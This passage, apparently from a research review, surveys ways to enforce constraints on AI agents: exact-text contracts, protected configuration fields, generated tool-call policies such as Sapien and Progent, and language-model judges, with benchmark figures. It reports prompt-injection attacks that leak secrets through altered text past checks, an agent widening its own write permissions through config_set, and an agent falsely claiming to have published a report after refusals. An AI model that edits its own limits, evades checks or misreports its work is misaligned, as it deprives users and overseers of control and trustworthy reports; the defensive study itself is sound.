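Line matching was meant to separate the two. At the start of a run, the check collects every non-comment line of at least eight characters from the files that hold secrets, then refuses any upload that contains one of those lines in full. In the first study, this stopped the secret in both runs of the attack that had succeeded through the mediator, and both honest uploads went through. In the second study, harmful runs fell only from four to two. The remaining two were repeats of a single task in which the upload contained the secret but no complete line from the file. In a separate 72-run study, an altered form of the secret got past the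 check in both attempts. The researchers' own detector missed three altered disclosures in that study, which they found only when they re-examined the saved uploads.

A pattern scanner can make the same mistake when it controls which calls reach a stronger check. In an 80-run follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa used a product that combines a scanner with a language-model judge. The judge receives only some of the calls the scanner flags. Two uploads with an altered secret never reached the judge, and the mediator delivered both.

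Singh and Srinivasa then tried listing what the agent may send, instead of what it may not. Their exact-text contract names one destination and four permitted texts. They tested three configurations, one of which used the contract, on an attack version and a harmless version of one task. They ran each configuration twice on each version, for 12 runs in total. Without the contract, the mediator delivered the secret in both attack runs. With it, both attacks failed, but so did both harmless uploads. The harmless uploads had the right words, but they marked a line break with the two characters `\n`, as the project's instructions did, and the contract required an actual line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent claimed to have published the report.

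In a four-run follow-up, the researchers converted equivalent ways of writing line breaks to a single form before comparing the text. The check then refused both attacks and accepted both harmless uploads. The earlier refusals had therefore come from how the contract represented the text, and restricting the payload did not in itself prevent useful work.

This small study tested one agent, running on one local model, against attacks that the researchers wrote by hand and did not adapt to the defences. By their calculation, zero harmful runs out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, and zero out of 2 with a rate of up to 78%. They also designed the normalized contract after seeing the exact one fail. The results are good evidence that these failures can happen, but they don't establish how often. What the contract accepts is more certain, because its code rejects every text outside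 a short, known set. That certainty is possible only because the agent had a single public message to send.

### Refusing changes to named settings

Settings are easier to protect than prose because each value has its own field. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) studied Dispach, a system whose agents can change their own configuration file through a tool named `config_set`. A user asked one agent to create a file where the agent had no permission to write. It added the user's whole home directory to its list of writable locations and then created the file.

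In response, the researchers put what they call a containment floor into `config_set`. This code refuses changes to six settings:

- the directories the agent may write to
- the people who may send it messages
- the network address on which it listens
- the name of the variable that holds its access token
- the list of commands it may not run
- the gate that blocks risky writes after the agent has read untrusted material

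The floor blocks any new value for the first five, even a stricter one, because the tool can't always distinguish a narrower limit from a wider one. It blocks a change to the gate only if the change turns the gate off. The agent may still change settings that give it abilities, such as its schedule.

In October 2026, Hossain and Mahmud reported how the floor compared with prohibitions in the agent's prompt. They wrote six requests that named a protected change and six that only described a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same Wi-Fi. All twelve gave the agent permission to change its settings. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna saved a forbidden value.

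| Defence | Requests that named the change | Requests that described a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the six settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the six effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Both prompts together | 1 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Floor | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prohibition worked on requests that used its own vocabulary and made no clear difference to the others. The floor doesn't depend on vocabulary, because the program that reads the file gives each field its meaning. `server.host` sets the address the agent listens on, whether the user asked for "network access" or for "my laptop to connect". Requests worded very differently lead to a write to the same field, so a rule on that field covers them all.

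*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a similar difference for Sharma's ContextCov. Agents followed project rules 88.3% of the time with checks outside the model, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Some of ContextCov's checks use a judge, however, so the difference can't be attributed to fixed rules alone.

Across the two main models and two versions of the floor, the agent saved no forbidden value in 167 cases. The code guarantees that result, so the 65 cases in which a model tried to save a forbidden value are more informative, because they show that the floor was tested. In another test of Dispach, with six hostile web pages, the agent also made no harmful writes, but the models hadn't attempted any.

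A fixed rule can report no violations because it never applies. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, describes prohibitions that depend on an argument the call doesn't have. The condition is then false, so the call goes through. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark with executable checks for 823 mandatory project rules, guards against a related error. Each check first selects the code its rule applies to, and returns "inapplicable" instead of a pass if it finds none. A check that selects too little code can still miss violations.

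The floor refuses a protected change even when the owner asks for it in conversation, because the tool can't distinguish the owner from a stranger whose message has reached the agent. The owner has to edit the file directly. The six legitimate changes the researchers used as controls succeeded about as often with the floor as without it, but none of them touched a protected field. The floor also covers only writes through `config_set`, so it offers no protection if the agent can edit the file through a shell. Finally, someone has to identify in advance which settings are limits. The developers have since expanded the list from six categories to nine, and the additions include the model provider's address.

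### When form can stand in for meaning

A fixed rule is reliable when it tests a feature that distinguishes texts that break a constraint from texts that keep to it. A rule that tests only whether "$30" appears on the page must accept both "Team costs $30" and "Team costs $30 until March, then $36", even if only one keeps to the constraint. Fixed rules are usually reliable for settings that a program interprets and for messages that may take only a few approved forms. They are often unreliable for sentences written for customers, because the effect of such a sentence depends on the sentences around it.

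*TellOnce* (2026), a system that learns rules from users' corrections to coding agents, sorts rules along these lines. It uses ordinary code to check rules that apply everywhere without exceptions, if a program can directly compute whether the agent complied. It sends rules that need interpretation to a judge. The system gives a rule to the agent as guidance only if it can't validate a reliable check, and leaves the rule inactive if its meaning remains unclear. It also doesn't simplify a requirement just to make it easier to verify. On the pricing page, that restriction would rule out replacing "name no customers" with a search for "Northwind Air" and counting the constraint as covered.

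The refund line suits an exact-text rule better, because the user asked the agent to leave it as it is. Some normalization would still be sensible, so that an extra space at the end of the line doesn't block the page. But it has to preserve differences that matter. A comparison that ignored all punctuation would treat $12.50 and $1250 as the same price.

Even with the right normalization, the rule can't stop the agent from adding a footnote that limits refunds to the first payment. A second exact-text rule could forbid new text outside the section on the annual plan, but the agent could still put the same sentence in that section, where the user wants new text and nobody has a list of acceptable wordings.

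## Turning the user's request into a check

An exact-text rule protects the refund line only if somebody writes the rule, and a user who wants a quick change to a web page usually won't. The agent's developer can't write it beforehand either. An ordinary app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions at install time. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, an agent's proper permissions depend on the task, so nobody knows them until the user states the task. Several systems therefore use a language model to translate each request into rules, which ordinary code then enforces.

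*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents an early prototype called Conseca. Its model receives the request, descriptions of the tools, and facts the developer trusts, such as the user's contacts. The model then writes a policy that lists, for each tool, whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like, and a reason that a person can read. In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The policy forbids deleting email and allows sending it only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with the word "urgent" in the subject.

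The last condition translates Alice's request poorly. She wanted replies to urgent messages, but the rule checks whether the reply's subject line contains the word "urgent". It would block a reply headed "Server down" and allow one headed "Not urgent".

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks they wrote themselves. The agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 without a policy. With a fixed policy that banned only deletion, it completed 12.2, but the policy didn't stop it from following a planted email's instruction to forward security reports. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test didn't measure how often Conseca's rules matched what a user meant.

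### How Sapien builds a policy

Conseca checks each call separately, which isn't enough for a request like "refund the person who sent me money last week". The recipient and the amount aren't in the request, so the agent has to look them up. Both of Conseca's designers later helped design *Sapien*, a system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst that can make a rule depend on the results of earlier calls. Its policy for the refund can require the agent to list the recent transactions first, then send money only to a sender in that list and only in an amount shown there.

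The model that writes the policy (the generator) sees only the user's prompt and the tools' documentation. It reads no files, web pages or emails, so text that an attacker has planted in them can't influence the initial rules. The generator drafts a policy, then corrects it against a checklist in a second call. The checklist includes, for example, whether the policy allows the read-only tools that the task needs.

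The policy is a regular expression, but it describes sequences of tool calls instead of sequences of characters:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `a . b` | Call `a`, then `b` |
| `a + b` | Call one or the other |
| `a*` | Call `a` any number of times |
| `a \|\| b` | Do both, with their steps in any order relative to each other |
| `a@x` | Store the arguments and result of the call under the name `x` |
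| `PREDICATE(p)` | The Python function `p` must accept this argument |
| `defer(g)` | Leave a gap for the generator to fill during the task |

Before each call, the engine checks whether the calls so far, followed by this one, could be the start of a sequence that the policy allows. If not, it refuses the call and reports the failed test to the agent. Sometimes the earlier calls fit the policy in two ways. For example, if the user has asked the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, the agent may search the inbox twice, and at first either search could belong to either job. The engine keeps both possibilities until a later call fits only one.

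Gaps handle requests that refer to something that isn't yet in the generator's input, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list". The initial policy only lets the agent fetch the list. Once the agent has fetched it, the generator writes another policy for the tasks on the list. This treats the list as part of the user's request, which is reasonable if the user wrote it but risky if other people can edit it. If the user of the pricing page had asked the agent to "update the page as the marketing brief says", the generator would have treated the brief's line about always mentioning Northwind Air as one of its instructions.

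### A policy for the pricing page

The following is a hand-written policy for the original pricing request, in slightly simplified Sapien notation. It assumes the user has given the file's path, since the generator can't look it up.

```
read_file(path="site/pricing.md")@old .
write_file(path="site/pricing.md", content=PREDICATE(page_ok))

def page_ok(new):
    return keeps_old_lines(new) and passes_judge(new)

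def keeps_old_lines(new):                      # code
    lines = iter(new.splitlines())
    return all(line in lines for line in old.result.splitlines())

def passes_judge(new):                         # judge
    questions = [
        "Does the new page describe an annual plan?",
        "Do the monthly prices and refund terms mean what they meant before?",
        "Is the new page free of anything that identifies a customer?",
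    ]
    return all(verify_with_ai(q, old.result, new) for q in questions)
```

The agent must read the page and may then write to it once. `keeps_old_lines` requires every line of the old page to appear in the new one, unchanged and in the same order, but allows new lines anywhere between them. Sapien uses `verify_with_ai` to put a yes-or-no question to a judge.

| Part of the request | What the policy tests | What decides |
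|---|---|---|
| Change the pricing page | The path, and reading before writing | Code |
| Leave the monthly prices and refund terms | Every old line is still there | Code |
| Leave them in effect too | No new sentence changes their meaning | Judge |
| Add the annual plan | The new text describes one | Judge |
| Name no customers | Nothing identifies a customer | Judge |
| The right annual price | Nothing | Nothing |

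The code catches two of the bad pages from earlier, the one with "first payment" in the refund line and the one with the Team plan at $36, because each is missing an old line. The test compares whatever the agent read with whatever it is about to write, so the generator didn't need the prices or the refund terms to write the test.

The same test would also refuse some good pages. If the old page has the heading "Two plans for every team", a careful agent would change "Two" to "Three", and the code would block the write. The code would miss a new footnote that limits refunds to the first payment, because the footnote leaves every old line in place. Only the judge can catch it. No part of the policy tests the annual price, because the generator has no information that the company has a price list.

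### Why the judge should only narrow

Sapien permits a call only if the code allows it and the judge accepts it. As with the two votes in *Pincer*, a planted sentence that fools the judge might get the misleading footnote published, but it can't override a refusal by the code.

If the judge could also overrule the code, it could allow harmless corrections such as "Three plans", but the system would then permit every call in R ∪ J, and anyone who could fool the judge could get any call approved. A person who isn't reading attacker-controlled text under time pressure is a better choice for overruling a refusal, though this means interrupting them.

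Narrowing also has drawbacks. Each extra question is another chance to refuse a good page by mistake. The protection also weakens as R grows. Here R contains every page that keeps the old lines and adds any text, so only the judge checks what the agent writes about the annual plan.

### What the rules ruled out

Most tests of such systems plant malicious instructions and count how often the agent obeys, so a policy gets credit for attacks the model would have ignored anyway. *Sapien* uses a stricter test. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and counts an attack as successful if the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

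For each attack, an automated check first looked for a tool the attack needed and the policy forbade. Where the benchmark supplied a known attack sequence, another check replayed it against the policy. A second agent then searched for a sequence the policy would allow, and the researchers decided the remaining cases by hand. They assumed that the generator would faithfully write the initial policy and fill gaps from text the attacker couldn't change, and that every judge would answer yes.

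The researchers compared their method with a tool allowlist, in which a model reads the prompt and lists the tools the agent may use, but doesn't limit their arguments. They used 949 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks in areas such as banking and email. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks using 32 applications, but no attacks, so the researchers wrote 212. Because of the cost, they ran all of Toolathlon with only one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and compared all four models on 20 randomly chosen tasks with 40 attacks.

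| Model | AgentDojo: allowlist | AgentDojo: Sapien | Toolathlon, 40 attacks: allowlist | Toolathlon, 40 attacks: Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

Sapien's policy ruled out 64.6% of all 212 Toolathlon attacks, and the allowlist ruled out 32.4%.

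The benchmarks differ so much because their attackers want different things. Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, such as one for sending email when the user has only asked about a calendar appointment, and even a plain list of allowed tools stops them. The Toolathlon attacks use the task's own tools and data. In one, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a "strong hire". The agent would write the summary to the same file with the same tool even without the attack. An unfaithful pricing page is a problem of this second kind.

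### The attacks that remained

Of the attacks that Sapien didn't rule out, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon were semantic, meaning that deterministic rules can't distinguish the good action from the bad one. Usually the harm was in text the agent produced, such as a file, a message or its final answer. In the other semantic cases, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from a source the attacker could write to.

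On the full Toolathlon suite, 75 of the 212 attacks remained despite rules that were written for the specific task and could use earlier results. If the 84% applies to that suite, about 63 of those, or 30% of all the attacks tried, were semantic, so catching them would require judging what the content means. This is the most direct measurement so far of the gap between checking a call and checking its content.

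The figure doesn't show that judges fail on those attacks, because the evaluation tested only the deterministic rules and assumed that every judge was fooled. An attack that a judge would have caught in practice still counts as a success. The semantic group also combines content that a judge was supposed to check with content that the policy left unrestricted, so we can't work out how many attacks a good judge would stop.

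The AgentDojo figure also includes a goal that involves no write, in which the attacker only wants the agent to say a particular sentence in its answer. No check on tool calls can prevent this. This goal accounts for 36% of the successful attacks. If all of those were in the semantic group, the semantic share of the other successes is about 72% instead of 82.1%. Because people chose the attacks in both benchmarks, neither benchmark's percentage estimates how often an honest agent gets the content wrong.

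### Rules that don't match the request

The rule engine applies a mistaken rule as consistently as a correct one. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses fixed logical rules to check tool calls, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". The generator makes some rules too strict and others too loose.

Some of Sapien's policies were too loose. On Toolathlon, loose policies accounted for the other 16% of the remaining attacks. They often fixed the repository or folder for a write but not the exact file, so an attacker could change another file in the same place. On AgentDojo, one policy fixed which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient. Another misspelled the parameter it was meant to restrict, which left the real one unrestricted.

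Other policies were too literal. One user wrote "London Luxury Hotel", but the database stored the name as "London Luxury", so the policy rejected the right hotel. Judges made similar mistakes. One blocked the agent from updating a "standing order" for rent because the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment.

These errors caused relatively few tasks to fail. On AgentDojo, agents completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without. Whether agents recovered from a refusal depended on what the engine had refused. On the full Toolathlon suite, agents resolved 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals led to an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed, mostly because the engine had blocked the change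 the user wanted. A refused write to a pricing page would be like the AgentDojo cases, since the write is the whole task.

Other measurements suggest that models omit conditions more often than they invent them. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined access rules that a model wrote directly from a description. The model left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that depended on who owned a record, and the status condition in 44% of those that depended on a record's status. A rule for "the assigned nurse", for example, could become a rule for any nurse and still compile without an error. *NOMOS* cites a similar imbalance for AgentSpec, another rule language, in a test with robots and other embodied agents. About 96% of the rules a model generated were correct, but they covered only 71% of what they should have.

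*NOMOS* also counted rules that couldn't work at all. A model extracted 79 candidate rules from an airline's policy and 53 from a retailer's, and 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules had a structural defect. One retail rule required customers to identify themselves before the agent used any tool, including the two tools that identify customers. Simple comparisons with the tools' documentation were enough to find these defects, but they couldn't find a telecom rule with its meaning reversed. The policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the extracted rule forbade the request when the bill was overdue. When this rule was tested on recorded conversations that had ended well, it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Replaying old conversations is a good test for a standing rule, but it can't test a policy that a model has just written for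 one user's request, because there are no past conversations to replay.

Writing the policy also takes time. On the full Toolathlon suite, tasks averaged 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. The generator took 148 of those 679 seconds, but the policy saved some time by leading agents to finish in fewer steps. The shorter AgentDojo tasks averaged 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without. Writing the policy took about two-thirds of the time with Sapien. Checking a call against the finished rules took less than a millisecond, and calls to judges added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per AgentDojo task. A small edit to a pricing page could easily take less time than writing the policy for it.

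### Requests that leave things out

Sapien's policy is no more precise than the user's request. If the user asks the agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains emails from two Bobs, the policy allows a reply to either, even if an attacker sent one of the emails. If the request is "handle my inbox", the policy has to allow almost anything the agent can do with an inbox. Sapien's designers suggest detecting such requests and asking the user before writing the policy, but they haven't built this.

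*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise the policy, the set of rules for which calls the agent may make, as the agent learns more. A new policy takes effect automatically if it allows only calls that the old one allowed. Any other change needs approval. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. For example, when the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model can narrow a rule that allowed messages to anyone so that it allows messages only to that name. If a planted instruction leads the model to add a rule for sending email, the solver detects that the new policy allows more, and the change is held for approval.

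With GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent, 2.5% with the initial rules alone, and 1.0% with updates. Every expansion was approved automatically, but only 6% of updates were expansions. The 1.0% is hard to compare with Sapien's results, which look worse, because Shi and colleagues counted how many planted attacks worked, so attacks that the model ignored count in Progent's favour. They also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as putting a false sentence on a page that the agent is supposed to edit.

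*NOMOS* retested Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a much smaller open model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. These percentages deserve some caution because Progent is a competitor and the test covered only 16 tasks. All 16 attacks that got through occurred in tasks such as "pay the bill, like last month", where the user never named the recipient's account. Rules written from the prompt couldn't specify an account number that wasn't in it. NOMOS blocked the attacks with a company rule that allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or already paid. In one of these tasks, the rule also blocked the legitimate payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

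Asking the user can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an instruction to stop and ask before writing to anything outside the system or to any target the user hadn't named. On 115 tasks that were ambiguous or involved dependent steps, the instruction reduced GPT-5.4's violation rate from 18.3% to 5.2%, but also its completion rate from 95.7% to 79.1%. Two other models showed a similar tradeoff. The instruction was only part of the prompt, so nothing forced the models to follow it.

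### Rules that a company writes once

The NOMOS rule about recipients came from a written company policy that applies to every customer. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns such documents into code. A model first finds the passages that apply to each tool and writes examples of requests that comply with or break them. A second step turns the examples into tests and generates a guard, a function that runs before the tool. It then revises the guard until the tests pass or the attempts run out. For an airline's cancellation tool, the guard might check whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours or bought insurance.

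The best guards passed 82% of 61 separate tests when people matched the passages to the tools, and 75% when a model did the matching as well. On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, the fully automatic version raised the agent's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%. These results come from 2025 models on a short policy document. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a product that now includes ToolGuard and stores the generated guards for reuse.

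A company can have an expert review guards like these before anyone relies on them, which is impractical for a policy made for one request. But a company's rules can't include what a particular user wants left alone. Progent uses both kinds of rules and applies the fixed ones first, so that the rules for a task can't permit what the fixed ones forbid. The software company could have a fixed rule that only its lawyers may change refund terms, while the user's request supplies the rule against naming customers.

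Written policies can be as vague as prompts. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found passages in agent benchmark policies that leave cases unaddressed or contradict themselves, so a competent agent could justify more than one action. A model that compiles such a passage into a guard has to pick one reading, and the guard then enforces that reading on everybody.

Guards and Sapien's policies also run only when the agent calls a tool. Zwerdling and colleagues note that their system can't detect when an agent fails to take an action the policy requires. Similarly, an agent could read the pricing page, write nothing and tell the user that the annual plan is now online without breaking any rule in the policy above.

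## Classifiers and language-model judges that read the content

Under the hand-written policy for the pricing page, a language model answers some questions, such as whether a new footnote changes the refund terms. Models' accuracy on such questions depends heavily on the input they receive and whose rules they apply.

### Three kinds of input

A fixed-category classifier sorts text into harm categories that its developers chose before training, such as violence, self-harm or hate speech. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are well-known examples. Neither is designed to block the changed refund line, which fits none of their harm categories.

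A policy-following classifier receives a text and a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one that returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A company can change the rules by editing the policy, without collecting examples and retraining the model. But the model's job becomes harder because, as *LPG* (2026) points out, it has to read a policy that may be long, find the clauses that apply and base its verdict on them.

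A judge can also receive the user's request, the old page and the new page. It may be the same model as a policy-following classifier, but these inputs let it compare the two versions.

| Constraint on the pricing page | Fixed categories: new text only | Written policy and new text | Request, old page and new page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the link checker before saving | No | No | No |
| "Northwind Air" must not appear | No | Yes | Yes |
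| Monthly prices and refund terms stay as they are | No | Only if the policy quotes the old terms | Yes |
| The annual price matches the price list | No | Only if the policy gives the price | Only if somebody adds the price list |
| Whether "name no customers" rules out "a major Dutch airline" | No | Only if the policy covers descriptions | It can estimate what the user meant |

"Yes" means only that the inputs contain the answer, and the model can still get it wrong. A fixed category can also match a user's constraint, for example if the user wants no personal data on the page.

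*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that review an agent's actions respond to permission or only to the kind of action. Each of its 50 scenarios places the same operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. Two contexts permit the operation and two forbid it, for instance because somebody has revoked the agent's authority. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 contexts, and all three agreed on 186.

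The test set had 160 contexts, 80 with permitted operations and 80 with forbidden ones. Qwen3Guard approved all the permitted operations but also 72 of the forbidden ones, because it screens for harmful content and an unauthorized refund reads much like an authorized one. Two models that applied the written policy, gpt-oss-safeguard and the general model Qwen3.5-27B, decided all 160 correctly. Nemotron, another general model, let through 58 of the 80 forbidden operations even though its prompt contained the same policy.

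### Rules that were not in the training data

A user's constraints are usually new to the model, so a useful test has unfamiliar rules. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 543 conversations between simulated customers and company chatbots. Each conversation comes with a policy, and the median policy has 10 rules. The researchers also trained their own classifier, also called DynaGuard, on rules such as "Do not give discounts", and kept all the test's rules out of its training data.

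They scored models by F1, which combines recall (the share of violations that the model flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are right). The largest version of DynaGuard scored 73.1%, slightly above the 70.1% of GPT-4o-mini, a general model. Two fixed-category classifiers, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, scored 20.9% and 13.1% on these rules, which were of the kind a company writes for itself. They averaged 80.0% and 72.1% on six ordinary safety tests, which covered the categories they were built to detect. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found a similar weakness with rules drawn from the EU's AI Act, where three versions of Llama Guard averaged F1 scores between 13% and 50%.

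Newer models do better, but their results depend on whose rules the test uses. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second test, AdaptiveSafety, with 1,000 examples, mostly records of agents at work. Its policies have 1 to 100 rules. Some examples keep the record and change a permission or an exception in the policy, while others keep the policy and change what the agent did. The paper reports models' precision and recall on both tests, from which one can calculate the two error rates.

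| Model | AdaptiveSafety: violations missed | AdaptiveSafety: false alarms | DynaBench (Hoover's test): violations missed | DynaBench: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fixed categories | 74% | 8% | 98% | 0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 27% | 45% | 31% | 9% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 18% | 3% | 25% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 42% | 25% | 9% |
| Jev, which gives a probability for each rule | 12% | 23% | 28% | 5% |

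Both specialized models had far lower false positive rates on the test that their own developers had built. DynaGuard's rate was five times as high on the other test, and AdaGuard's was seven times as high. GPT-5.2's developer built neither test, yet its false positive rate was 9% on one and 42% on the other. A single published accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will handle a particular user's rules. Feng and colleagues recommend testing a guard on the policies of the application where it will run.

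OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the company's own tests, which used a stricter standard in which the model had to classify a text correctly under several policies at once. Gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got every label right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 and 32.5% for the model OpenAI trained it from. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than a model reasoning from a policy. A company could collect that many examples for a permanent rule about personal data, but nobody has them for one user's instructions about one page.

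A judge's accuracy also depends on how the policy is written. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a filter meant to keep confidential data from leaking through coding agents, tested several versions of the instructions for the same model, each on 927 prompts. With a full policy in ordinary prose, the model classified 96.8% of prompts correctly and wrongly flagged 3.0% of acceptable ones. It classified 90.7% correctly when the same policy was a structured JSON rubric, and 64.6% with a single line of instructions. Adding irrelevant text to match the length of the full policy didn't help, so the benefit came from what the policy explained. A judge checking a one-line constraint such as "Name no customers" would probably do better with an explanation of what counts as naming one.

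### A classifier trained on the wrong text

A classifier can also fail because its training text differs from what it has to check. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls in up to four stages: fixed rules, a classifier, a judge and a person. To test it, Fokou fed 280 harmful and 50 legitimate tool calls directly into the system, as though an attacker already controlled the agent.

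In its strictest configuration, the system blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions, a false positive rate of 36%. The classifier caused 14 of these false blocks. Its developers had trained it to distinguish prompt injections from harmless text, but here it assessed calls that wrote files, deleted files, sent emails or made web requests. It labelled the 14 harmless calls as injections with the maximum confidence of 1.00, so raising the confidence threshold would not have helped.

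The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence that the classifier can recognize attacks than it seems, because a classifier that mistakes ordinary file writes for attacks will also stop attacks that consist of file writes. In the default configuration, seven kinds of action, including writing a file, skip the classifier and go to the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. That configuration blocked 277 of the 280 attacks and none of the 50 legitimate actions.

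Zero false positives out of 50 is compatible with an actual rate of about 6%. Fokou had also added rules after finding gaps with the test cases, so the results on those cases are probably somewhat better than they would be on new ones. Fokou suggests retraining the classifier on labelled agent actions. That should reduce the false blocks, but a classifier trained to separate harmful actions from harmless ones still wouldn't detect whether this user wanted the refund line changed.

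### Many rules, exceptions and small differences

The pricing request has only a few constraints, while a company's policy may have dozens, some of which modify others. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply such policies to 1,000 simulated conversations between people and chatbots, on subjects such as fraud, privacy and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies. The first has an average of 16 independent rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions to make about 29, and the third has about 33, written in an invented vocabulary. The model has to list exactly the rules that the conversation violates, usually five to seven.

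GPT-5.5 produced the exact list for 54.0% of conversations with the first policy, 35.3% with the second and 12.9% with the third. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on the first and third, at 58.1% and 13.7%.

These scores look very low partly because one mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. If a model judged each rule correctly 96.2% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 rules right in about 54% of cases and all 29 right in about 33%, which is close to GPT-5.5's actual score. The drop from the first policy to the second therefore doesn't by itself show that exceptions are hard. Better evidence is that exceptions were the largest source of errors for most models, though they make up about a fifth of the rules in the second policy. The invented vocabulary did add difficulty beyond the number of rules, because a model with 96.2% accuracy per rule would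 get all 33 right in about 28% of cases, more than double the actual score.

The labels limit how precisely such results can be interpreted. Three language models chose the labels by majority vote, and human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they sampled. GPT-5.5's error rate of about 4% per rule is low enough that some of its apparent mistakes could be errors in the labels.

Several models did much better when asked about one rule at a time. With the second policy, the share of exact lists rose from 2.0% to 42.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and from 35.3% to 51.5% for GPT-5.5. With the first policy, however, GPT-5.5's score fell from 54.0% to 47.8%. The researchers had also selected the relevant parts of the policy for each question, which a system in daily use would have to do itself. Even so, the gains support asking a judge narrow questions, as *Sapien* does.

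Zhang and colleagues found that models often reacted to a keyword without checking how the sentence used it. GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook a claim for the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to somebody else. On the pricing page, a model that does this might flag a harmless new sentence because it contains the word "refund" but accept "Payments after the first month are final", which limits refunds without using the word.

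The effect of policy length is less clear. Hoover and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen3, a general model, declined as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. But AdaGuard-8B classified 88.4% of its own test cases correctly when the policy had 51 to 100 rules, almost the same as its overall 89.5%. This suggests that training on long policies helps, but it doesn't prove that length is harmless, because the examples with long policies also differed from the others in content.

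Small differences in a text can decide whether a write is acceptable, as the word "first" did in the refund line. The paired contexts in the study by Jing and colleagues are a fair test of whether a model can detect such differences, since only the evidence about permission changes. Two models scored perfectly on those pairs, but only one did nearly as well on a second set of 1,215 access requests, which used formal policies from public software projects. Qwen3.5-27B decided 99.1% of them correctly, while gpt-oss-safeguard managed only 84.2%, mainly because it refused 174 of 767 valid requests. For example, it denied an employee access to an expense report she had submitted, although the policy indirectly gave submitters that access.

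These benchmarks all use conversations, prompts, agent records or access requests. None measures how often a judge finds one altered word in a long document or one unfaithful sentence in a long summary. Their error rates are therefore at best a rough guide to how a judge would handle the pricing page, particularly if the page were 50 times as long.

### Verdicts the system can't read

A judge's answer has to be in a form that the software using it can process. Jing and colleagues compared several ways of asking for a verdict. One prompt required the model to list its findings, the supporting evidence and the policy's requirements along with its decision. With this prompt, Qwen3.5-9B failed to return a usable decision for 117 to 124 of the 160 test cases, depending on the run, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B failed for 48 to 50.

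The system blocked every operation for which the judge gave no usable decision, which made the judge look very safe. In an initial run with this prompt, the smaller model let through none of the forbidden operations, but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. When the researchers kept the prompt but forced the output into a fixed JSON format, the model still let through no forbidden operations and approved 71 of the 80 permitted ones. Both versions would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only blocked attacks.

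### Google's semantic governance policy

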